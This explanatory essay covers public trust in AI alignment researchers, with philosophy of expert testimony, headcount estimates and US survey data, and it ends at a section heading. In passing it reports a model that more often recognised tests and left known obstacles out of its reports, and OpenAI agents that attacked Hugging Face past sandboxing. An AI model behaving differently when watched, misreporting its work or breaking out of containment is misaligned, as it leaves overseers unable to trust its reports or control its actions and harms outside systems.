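# Public trust in AI alignment research, and how few people know anyone who does it

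## What alignment research is and how laypeople can judge experts

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring systems in use and policy work. Alignment researchers' warnings and assurances now reach many people through the news, but very few people can have met anyone who does the work, so most have to decide how far to trust strangers on a technical subject.

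### What the researchers do and what they claim

Developers train modern AI models on examples and feedback, so nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its code. In one common training method, people compare a model's answers, and the model is adjusted towards the answers they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes scalable oversight, a line of research into ways to supervise models on tasks where the supervisor knows less than the model does. In one proposal, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and the supervisor judges which side won. Researchers can test such a technique on tasks where the model's ability lies between the supervisor's and an expert's. The expert then grades how well the supervisor did.

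Other researchers work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, because good behaviour in a test may not reveal how the model arrived at it. Others run evaluations. They might measure whether a model will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical, or pose as a malicious user and try to break its safeguards.

Few people do alignment research. Some work on alignment teams at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, which test models and study ways of controlling them, in university research groups, or at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Company staff can work with a model before its release, while outsiders generally depend on whatever access the company grants.

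The field has no agreed boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should cover every effort to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, but they find that many people in the field reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems. They add that such boundaries influence whom the public and politicians treat as an expert. A newspaper's "AI safety expert" might study discrimination in hiring software or whether a model would resist being switched off.

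Alignment researchers make three kinds of claims to the public. Some are about risk, such as the claim that advanced AI could escape human control, and these rest on forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet. Others are that a certain model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release, and these rest on tests that the seller mostly runs itself. The rest are about methods, for example that a monitor can catch a model misbehaving by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Specialists with the right model and enough computing power can often repeat the experiments behind a method, but laypeople can't.

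### Why deferring to experts is rational, and where it stops working

*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), gives the standard account of this predicament. Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim and a layperson has none. Hardwig argues that the layperson can still rationally believe the claim if they have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. He argues that the belief can be rational even if the layperson could not do the inquiry, weigh its results or perhaps even understand them.

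All four conditions hold for someone who reads that a new model is safe. Using the model for a week would not help them much in checking that claim. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model showed more signs of "evaluation awareness" than its predecessor, meaning that it more often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Good behaviour when a model recognises a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If specialists struggle with that problem, a customer has little chance of judging the model's safety by using it.

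Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Similarly, a university alignment researcher is a layperson about much of what happens inside a company's lab.

Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer to experts. He allows the layperson to refuse when an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for peers or giving in to pressure from them. He also concedes that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis. AI companies have a stake in their products, and experts disagree widely about the larger risks, so the advice to defer doesn't help with the questions people most want answered.

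### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) argues that laypeople can use facts about speakers as evidence without mastering the subject. For example, you have more reason to believe a difficult mathematical proposition if it comes from a mathematics professor you know than if it comes from a nine-year-old. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

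Readers can apply the list to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. By releasing Astra, OpenAI therefore implied that the model's protections were good enough.

**Arguments.** OpenAI published a system card, a document that sets out a model's test results and safeguards. According to the card, the model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, took the similar scores as bad news. He expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to get harder, so he thinks merely matching the earlier model means falling behind. A novice can understand both interpretations and still have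 no way to choose between them. Goldman argues that laypeople often cannot judge how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, even when they understand the evidence. He suggests they check instead whether one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. That requires an exchange between the two sides, which a system card does not provide, and Goldman warns that a practised debater can seem better informed than he is.

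**Agreement.** Counting heads is tempting, and Goldman shows with a little probability theory when it misleads. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim. The weight of their joint opinion is a ratio: how likely they would both be to believe the claim if it were true, divided by how likely they would both be to believe it if it were false. That ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X believes | true) ÷ P(X believes | false)] × [P(Y believes | X believes, true) ÷ P(Y believes | X believes, false)]

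In an example with invented numbers, X would believe the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the first factor is 4. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time whether or not X is right, the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y checks the work, and agrees with a correct X 90% of the time but a mistaken X only 45% of the time, the second factor is 2 and the product of the two factors is 8.

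The value of OpenAI's internal sign-off as evidence depends on whether the reviewers would have objected to a bad case. The company says that its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to the organisation whose decision they review, and an outsider cannot estimate how likely they would be to object to a bad case.

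Experts disagree on the broader claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts and also found them sharply divided over how likely catastrophic outcomes are. They disagreed more on topics such as misalignment, where there is no historical record to calibrate against.

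**Appraisals by others.** Goldman counts degrees and professional accreditation here, since they record the judgement of established experts. Alignment research has no licensing body or standard degree, so the remaining appraisals are outside reviews of the work. For example, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that before the public launch of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, the US government asked the company to limit access to "trusted partners" so that its capabilities could be assessed. Assessing what a model can do is only part of judging whether its safeguards will hold. Critics like Mowshowitz do appraise the safeguards, but readers then have to judge how much to trust the critic. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough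 when it mattered most.

**Interests and biases.** A layperson can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies have comparable motives. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic, which had recently released a new model, was listing its shares on the stock market that day, 19 November 2026. Such a company has reasons to want its product to look safe, whatever its researchers privately think. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders have trouble detecting it. A research community may overstate its evidence to attract funding. That worry also applies to independent alignment researchers, whose grants and jobs depend on other people taking the risk seriously.

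Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can check the prediction on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about astronomy. Failures of AI safeguards are sometimes just as visible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI concedes the incident showed that it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from outside systems) alone. Successes are much harder to identify, because an uneventful year might mean that the safeguards worked or that the model was never dangerous. Anyone who waits to see whether experts are right about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, will learn the answer too late to use it.

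Neil Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that the criteria on Goldman's list fail where people need them most. For example, judging whether scientists agree for good reasons requires knowing how much they should rely on each other, which varies by field. Both sides of a long-running dispute can produce credentials, track records and accusations of bias. Levy thinks people do use these criteria, but only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones.

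Levy seems right when the question is whether AI threatens humanity, because a newcomer who applied all five tests carefully could end up on either side. He is less persuasive when the question is a company's claim about its product. A layperson doesn't need expertise in machine learning to notice that nobody outside the company has examined the evidence, and that is a sound reason to be somewhat less confident in the claim.

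### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust, in this setting, is the willingness to rely on people whose work one cannot check. Surveys often measure it with a single question about how much the respondent trusts scientists. Seyd (2025), in *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*, considers that too crude, because trust draws on several separate judgements. Researchers commonly distinguish four:

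- competence: the scientists know their subject and do the work well;
- integrity: they are honest and follow the evidence;
- benevolence: they care about the people their work affects;
- openness: they disclose their methods and doubts, and they listen.

The four do not always go together. Someone may consider OpenAI's researchers brilliant and still doubt that the company would publish a result that delayed a launch, and a single trust score would hide the difference. Seyd adds that a lack of trust is not the same as distrust. A person who has never heard of alignment research, for example, neither trusts nor distrusts it.

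Public trust in scientists is fairly high. Seyd cites a survey across 68 countries in which it averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, with no country below the midpoint. He also cites findings that people trust scientists at universities and research institutes more than those at private companies. Neither result measures trust in alignment researchers, but many of them work for companies, so people may trust them less than scientists in general.

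A poll can measure how much the public trusts alignment researchers, but not whether they are trustworthy, meaning that they deserve that trust. Seyd argues that misplaced trust is no better than a lack of trust, and often worse, because it leaves people open to false claims. If GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards are weak, anything that raises public confidence in them does harm. If the warnings about advanced AI are correct, public indifference to the people giving them could be very harmful. More trust is good only where researchers have earned it, and showing that they have requires evidence other than opinion polls.

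### What knowing a researcher could add

Hardwig describes how people usually find an expert they can rely on. When he is told to see a cardiologist, he asks his own doctor and other local physicians which one is good. He is still relying on experts, but the chain starts with somebody he knows. Most people have a doctor to ask, or a relative who is a nurse. They usually have nobody like that to ask about alignment research. They hear plenty about the field from the media but almost nothing from anyone they know. Hardwig accepts that laypeople cannot rationally defer to experts if they have no way of finding out who the experts are.

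Acquaintance here means knowing someone in the field personally, so that each would recognise the other and could get in touch. It could improve several items on Goldman's list. He observes that novices often meet expert arguments second-hand, in press accounts that lack detail. A friend in the field can explain the arguments more fully and patiently answer basic questions. She can also informally appraise other experts by saying whose work her colleagues respect and which headlines they dismiss. It is easier to see a friend's incentives than a stranger's, and easier to tell whether she acts on what she says. If Levy is right that people can only extend trust they already have, acquaintance matters even more, because it is one way for that trust to begin.

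Knowing an alignment researcher would not enable anyone to check the field's claims. A friend who works on interpretability may know little about how another team tested a model, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from repeating what she does know. She can also offer only one opinion. If she would share her colleagues' belief whether or not it was true, then by Goldman's arithmetic her agreement adds nothing to theirs. People also tend to trust a friend's employer because they know the friend is honest and kind, although she may have had no say in the decision to release the model.

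## How many people have heard of the field and how many could know someone in it

In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, about 95% of American adults said they had heard or read at least a little about AI, and nearly half said a lot. Many also know that some people close to the technology are worried, since 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed news of calls for a slowdown. But a person can follow that news without realising that alignment research exists, and pollsters seldom ask about the field.

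### What the public has heard of

The research non-profit Rethink Priorities covers a closely related subject, attitudes to AI, in Pulse, its large survey of US adults. Between February and April 2025, it asked about 5,600 people how much they worried about AI's effect on their lives and on society. About 37% answered "only a little bit", 19% "not at all" and 29% "a fair amount". About half the sample also rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 1.2 for a statement that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 for one that developers should speed up.

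The respondents had the statement in front of them, so someone who had never thought about the matter could agree with it on the spot. The 1.2 therefore doesn't establish that alignment researchers have got their message across, though they may have.

People who agreed that AI poses severe dangers also tended to agree with a statement about biased algorithms and privacy, even when the statement ranked those harms above more speculative ones. Rethink Priorities suspects that the public tends to worry about AI in general, whereas advocates for one set of risks have sometimes disparaged those who work on the other. If so, the boundary disputes that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe mean little to most people, and a pollster who asks about "AI safety researchers" will get opinions about a loosely defined group.

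No published poll appears to measure how many people have heard of AI alignment. In 2022, however, the same organisation estimated awareness of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funded much of the early field. It put the share of US adults who had heard of the movement at 6.7% by a lenient standard and 2.6% by a strict one, which looked for signs that they knew what it was. The estimate predates the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX later that year, which put the movement's name in many more newspapers because FTX's founder was a major donor. The gap between the two standards still suggests that many people claim to recognise a name they don't really know. "AI safety" is made of two familiar words, so a poll on it would probably exaggerate awareness even more.

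### What AI specialists know about it

Someone who doesn't know an alignment researcher might ask a friend who works in AI, but that friend may not know much about alignment either. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from mainstream machine learning.

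A third of Field's respondents had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, or 70% among academics. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his data 21% knew it well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it.

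More of the same experts knew the alignment problem than knew either of two machine learning terms that Field took from Stanford courses. About 43% had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, and 41% with Markov random fields. AI research is a collection of specialities, and people in one often don't know the vocabulary of another.

The sample probably makes the field look better known than it is, however. People who work as safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, and Field recruited most of them through the fellowship that funded the survey. If all of them knew instrumental convergence well, only about one in eight of the other respondents did. People already interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to answer the email.

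People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. And 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field thinks unfamiliarity may make experts sceptical. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", against 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, at 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also gave each participant a short passage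 to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk, but opinions barely changed. One passage is a weak test of the effect of real familiarity, but the result gives little support to the hope that sceptics simply haven't heard the argument.

### How many people do the work

No register of alignment researchers exists, so anyone counting them has to decide who belongs. The most detailed attempt, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), lists organisations and estimates the staff of each. The totals are 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time job, which two half-time people could share.)

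These numbers are less certain than they look. The author consulted team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. He counted 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader put the safety team there at more than 40. His count mostly leaves out people who work on safety outside a dedicated team or organisation. Another reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that he might be undercounting the present by 50–100%. The author replied that he had added organisations and changed how he modelled their early growth, which would explain part of the revision.

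A Bloomberg columnist's count of safety staff at four AI companies also suggests that the total is low. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, reports that she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat objects that the count has no definition of safety work, so some of the 373 may do jobs that the 2025 analysis would have left out.

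The newest estimate, from 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* in February 2026, is much higher, at "a few thousand" people focused on the most important risks from advanced AI. The organisation, which gives career advice and encourages people to enter the field, thinks the 2025 total of 1,100 may be too low because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. It gives no list to check its own figure against. A reply on the newsletter of Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, puts the number working on misalignment at "thousands rather than tens of thousands", but the two sources are too closely connected for their agreement to add much.

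Most of these people don't work on the problem the public warnings are about. The forum post *PSA*, written by people who work in AI safety, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. It names only a few groups that do: the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. It classes most of the field's other work as indirect, including capability tests, risk assessments and policy.

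One commenter thought this was a significant overstatement and estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". He included research on supervising today's models and on how their training generalises, because he expects many of the lessons to carry over to stronger systems. The original, narrower list makes more sense to someone who thinks methods for current models will fail on superintelligent ones. The number of alignment researchers therefore depends on a technical dispute that outsiders can't settle.

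### The chance of knowing one of them

No public survey appears to have asked people whether they know an AI safety researcher, but the network scale-up method could provide an estimate. Researchers developed it to count groups that are hard to survey, such as homeless people. They ask a sample of the public how many members of the group they know, then divide the average by the average number of people they know in total. If respondents know an average of 600 people, including an average of 0.6 homeless people, then about one person in a thousand is homeless.

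Few people could say how many people they know, so researchers estimate the number from groups of known size. If one person in 200 has a certain first name and you know three people who have it, you probably know about 600 people in all. McCormick, Salganik and Zheng (2010) refined this technique in *How Many People Do You Know?* and put the American average at roughly 600.

For alignment research, the calculation runs in the opposite direction, from the size of the group to the share of the public who know a member. Let N be the number of researchers, T the population and k the number of people that each person knows. If acquaintances were a random draw from the population, the chance that any one of them was not a researcher would be 1 − N/T. The chance that none of the k acquaintances was a researcher would be (1 − N/T)^k. So the chance of knowing at least one is

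1 − (1 − N/T)^k

which is close to kN/T when the result is small. With k = 600, T = 340 million and N = 600, and on the assumption that all 600 researchers live in the United States, kN/T is 360,000 ÷ 340 million. That is about 1 person in 945.

The table repeats the calculation for other counts. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, since *PSA* gives no number, and 3,000 represents "a few thousand".

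| Who counts | Number | Chance that an American knows at least one |
|---|---|---|
| People working directly on superintelligent alignment, narrowly defined | 50 | 1 in 11,300 |
| Direct alignment work, broadly defined | 300 | 1 in 1,890 |
| Technical AI safety staff, 2025 | 600 | 1 in 945 |
| All AI safety staff, 2025 | 1,100 | 1 in 516 |
| Everyone focused on the main risks from advanced AI, 2026 | 3,000 | 1 in 189 |
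| Doctors in the United States | about 1 million | 5 in 6 |

The table includes doctors for comparison. The country has roughly a million of them, so someone with 600 randomly chosen acquaintances would know between one and two on average, besides any doctor they see as a patient. More than 99% of Americans know nobody in AI safety, even on the highest count of the field. If only technical staff are counted, then for every American who knows a researcher, several hundred have followed the news of calls for a slowdown.

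The 2025 analysis found that the field's technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would take about twelve years for 1 American in 100 to know one of them.

The true shares are almost certainly lower than the table suggests, because people's acquaintances are not a random sample of the population. Six hundred researchers with 600 acquaintances each have 360,000 in total, but that counts a person once for every researcher they know. Alignment researchers are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where they share offices, housemates and friends. If people who knew any researcher knew five on average, only 72,000 people would know one, or about 1 American in 4,700. Researchers in London also have fewer American acquaintances. If a third of the 600 lived abroad and knew nobody in the United States, the estimate would fall from 1 in 945 to about 1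 in 1,400, even with no overlap.

The chances of knowing a researcher also depend heavily on where someone lives. Suppose half of the 360,000 links went to residents of the Bay Area, which has a little under eight million people. Ignoring overlap, about 1 in 43 of them would know a technical researcher, compared with 1 in 1,850 people in the rest of the country. The split is invented, but there must be some imbalance like it. This matters for trust because a software engineer in San Francisco may be able to ask a friend what the researchers are like, while a nurse in Ohio almost certainly can't.

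A direct survey would be unlikely to improve on these estimates. If 1 person in 945 knows a technical researcher, a poll of 1,000 people would find about one, and a survey as large as Pulse would find about six. A handful of respondents who misunderstood the question or ticked the wrong box would outnumber the real cases. Others would fail to report a researcher they know because they know only that the person "works in tech". Pollsters could get a better answer by asking researchers whom they know outside the field, since researchers are a small group and easy to find.

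Indirect contact is much more common. Hardwig found his cardiologist by asking doctors he already knew, and someone who doesn't know an alignment researcher might still know someone who does. If each person's 600 acquaintances were random and never overlapped, each person would have 360,000 acquaintances of acquaintances, and nearly half of Americans would have a technical researcher among them. Real social circles overlap heavily, so the true share must be much smaller, and few people would know which acquaintance to ask.

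## The Annenberg surveys comparing AI scientists with other scientists

People who have never met an alignment researcher may still have an opinion of AI scientists, a far larger group. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed Americans about AI scientists in 2024 and 2025, using questions it also asked about climate scientists and scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated AI scientists lowest of the three groups, but that politics influenced those ratings least.

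### Who answered and what they rated

Annenberg surveys a standing panel of US adults that the research company SSRS recruited by random sampling. Walter and colleagues used four rounds of these surveys. In early 2023, 1,638 panellists reported which media they followed and what they thought of scientists. In November 2023, Annenberg asked 767 people about climate scientists and 771 about scientists in general. In February 2024, it asked 779 about "scientists working on artificial intelligence" and 776 about scientists in general. In February 2025, it surveyed 1,716 people. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists Items* (2026), 859 of them rated scientists in general, while others rated AI scientists.

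From November 2023 on, each panellist rated only one group per round, so panellists weren't prompted to rate AI scientists lower by comparison. They rated 13 items on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers sort these items into five factors. The table gives an example item for each factor, with wording from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023 - 2024* (2024). The scores are simple averages of the item scores in the paper, and higher is always better.

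| Factor | Example item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | They are trustworthy | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Prudence | Their science "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones" (agreement lowers the score) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Unbiasedness | They give the public unbiased conclusions about their area | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
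| Self-correction | When they make a mistake, how often do they take responsibility for it? | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Benefit | Their findings have benefited people like me | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Across all 13 items, AI scientists averaged about 3.0 in 2025, while climate scientists and scientists in general each averaged about 3.3. The difference between AI scientists and each of the other groups was statistically significant, but the difference between those two groups was not.

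### What people held against AI scientists

Walter and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to the item about unintended consequences. AI scientists scored 2.33 on it in 2025, their lowest on any item. In February 2024, 59% of respondents agreed that AI scientists' work creates unintended consequences and only 9% disagreed. For scientists in general, 35% agreed and 24% disagreed.

That explanation fits the 2024 results better than the 2025 ones. In 2024, the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was widest on unintended consequences, at 0.67 points, with personal benefit close behind at 0.66. By 2025, the gap on unintended consequences had narrowed to 0.52, and the widest gap was on trustworthiness, at 0.59. Any explanation of the public's wariness of AI scientists should therefore give doubts about their honesty and values as much weight as worry about consequences.

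Prudence was also the lowest-rated factor for scientists in general, and remained so when the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the questions about them in February 2026. Respondents rated AI scientists and scientists in general similarly on the other two prudence questions. In February 2024, 35% said AI scientists feel superior to others, compared with 39% for scientists in general, and 43% said AI scientists cut corners to get grants and publish, compared with 40% for scientists in general. The main difference was that people were much more worried about where AI scientists' work leads.

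Many respondents had no firm view of AI scientists' trustworthiness. In the 2024 survey, 28% agreed that AI scientists were trustworthy, 27% disagreed and 45% neither agreed nor disagreed. For scientists in general, 55% agreed and 30% chose the middle option. Seyd's distinction between distrust and a lack of trust matters because much of AI scientists' low score comes from people who chose the middle option, some of whom may have known too little to judge.

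### How that compares with confidence in scientists generally

In February 2024, Annenberg also asked all 1,555 panellists how much they trusted various groups "to act in the best interest of people like you". This time the same people rated every group. The share who answered "a moderate amount" or more was:

- 72% for scientists;
- 52% for journalists;
- 50% for religious leaders;
- 46% for scientists working on AI;
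- 37% for business leaders.

Respondents rated AI scientists closer to business leaders than to other scientists. They may have pictured company staff, since so much AI research happens in companies, but nobody asked them whom they had in mind.

A general loss of faith in science can't explain the gap. Confidence did fall after the start of the pandemic. *The Surprising Truth About Trust in Science* (Pearson, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 87% of Americans were confident in 2020 that scientists act in the public interest, compared with 73% in 2023. The figure recovered slightly to 76% in 2024, according to *The Strange New Politics of Science* in Issues in Science and Technology. Annenberg's own measure for scientists in general was 70% in both February 2025 and February 2026. Americans trust scientists about as much as they did in 2024, and the only time Annenberg published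 this comparison, AI scientists were 26 points behind.

### A year of familiarity made little difference

New technologies often alarm people at first, so Walter and colleagues checked whether opinions improved as AI became more common. The average rating of AI scientists rose from about 2.9 in February 2024 to about 3.0 in February 2025, which was not a statistically significant change. They conclude that the negativity is more than a passing panic.

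However, one year is a short time to test that, and ChatGPT had already been public for 14 months when the first of the two surveys began, so comparing them would not show any improvement in opinion during those months. The individual items are more informative. The belief that AI scientists' findings benefit "people like me" rose from 3.15 to 3.34, the largest change on any AI item, while trustworthiness went from 2.99 to 2.97. Respondents apparently found more uses for the technology without coming to trust the scientists behind it more.

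In 2025, perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of support for federal funding of AI research, ahead of credibility and prudence. Respondents' political ideology did not predict that support once the researchers had accounted for the five factors. But ideology and the factors together explained only 20% of the variation in support for funding AI research, compared with 46% for science in general.

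### Whether AI scientists are a partisan subject

Liberals rated all three groups of scientists more highly than conservatives did, by 1.32 points for climate scientists, 0.85 for scientists in general and 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, 17% for scientists in general and 2% for AI scientists.

Media habits added little to predictions of how people rated AI scientists. Together with ideology, they explained 49% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and 38% for scientists in general, but only 7% for AI scientists. Annenberg recorded media habits in early 2023, two years before the last ratings, and some people must have changed what they watched in that time. Those changes can't fully explain the weak result for AI scientists, because the same 2023 data predicted 2025 views of scientists in general slightly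 better than 2024 views.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says that AI has not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

Since then, Democrats and Republicans have switched places in their confidence in AI. Researchers at Rutgers University ask Americans how much confidence they have in AI to act in the public interest, and count those who answer "a fair amount" or "a great deal" (Schumann, *Survey highlights emerging divide over artificial intelligence*). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, this share fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The overall figure stayed at about 46%, so the national total does not show the change.

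The 2026 Rutgers survey had 5,154 respondents, but they came from online panels that people join by choice, which makes its exact percentages less reliable than those of a random sample. Better samples confirm the direction. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs* (2026) gives the share of each party who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life:

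| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

These figures include independents who lean towards a party. Pew found the biggest shifts among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

The small gap between the parties in the Annenberg result could mean that politics is irrelevant to people's views, but given Pew's numbers, it could also mean that the parties were passing each other on the way to opposite positions. Annenberg last surveyed opinion on AI scientists in February 2025, around when the parties' levels of concern were converging. The gap between liberals and conservatives had already shrunk from 0.48 to 0.28 in a year. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey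 and colleagues, 2026) also calls AI relatively nonpartisan, but its data are from October 2025, soon after Pew found the parties equally concerned.

The current gap between the parties depends on the question asked. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. That five-point difference is much smaller than the one Rutgers found, and it could be partly chance. In the same Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But when Rutgers asked whether AI should be strictly regulated, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said yes. Annenberg's respondents were judging the government's record under a Republican president, which probably explains some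 of the wider gap.

Republicans and Democrats differ more in their opinions of some AI companies than of others. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The 2026 gap was 1 point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove certain safeguards.

None of these later polls asked about AI scientists. The Rutgers question is about confidence in AI itself, and someone can lose confidence in a technology while trusting the people who study its dangers. Attitudes to AI research don't simply follow attitudes to AI either. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research, although Pew had found a few months earlier that Democrats were at least as worried about AI as Republicans. Democrats also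 still have more confidence in scientists in general. Pearson reports that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had confidence in them in 2025. Democrats in 2026 might therefore extend their trust in scientists to those who work on AI, or their worry about AI might outweigh it. Nobody has published newer ratings of AI scientists that would show which happened.

### What the ratings can say about alignment researchers

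Alignment researchers are a small part of the group Annenberg asked about, AI scientists. If respondents pictured anyone in particular, it was probably someone who builds AI products. The average rating would hardly change even if the public admired alignment researchers without reservation.

The item on unintended consequences is especially hard to apply to alignment researchers. A respondent who thinks everybody in AI is reckless, alignment researchers included, would agree strongly that AI science creates unintended consequences. So would a respondent who has read an alignment researcher's warning and believes it, and both answers would lower the prudence score by the same amount. Many alignment researchers would give that answer themselves. AI scientists will score worse on this item as alignment researchers persuade more of the public that AI is dangerous.

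Some evidence suggests that respondents were judging the technology rather than the scientists. When Eom and colleagues asked about the use of AI in science and technology, without mentioning scientists, 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes. The Annenberg results on arrogance and cutting corners also fit this explanation, since people who thought AI scientists were personally reckless would presumably have rated them worse on those questions too.

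The low scores on trustworthiness, shared values and bias are harder to explain that way, because those items are about the scientists themselves. In 2024, only 15% of respondents agreed that AI scientists share their values, and 23% agreed that AI scientists give the public unbiased conclusions. A person can accept every warning about AI and still rate alignment researchers highly on both. If the public applies its general opinion of AI scientists to alignment researchers, they start with a disadvantage that would affect their reassurances as much as their warnings.

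Annenberg could divide its AI half-sample again, asking some panellists about "scientists who build AI systems" and others about "scientists who test whether AI systems are safe", to compare trust in the two kinds of scientist. With about 430 people in each group, a difference half as large as the 2025 gap in perceived trustworthiness between AI scientists and scientists in general should be easy to detect. Other pollsters have come closer to that comparison by asking whether people trust university researchers or companies on AI safety.

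## Polls from 2025 and 2026 on whom Americans trust about AI safety

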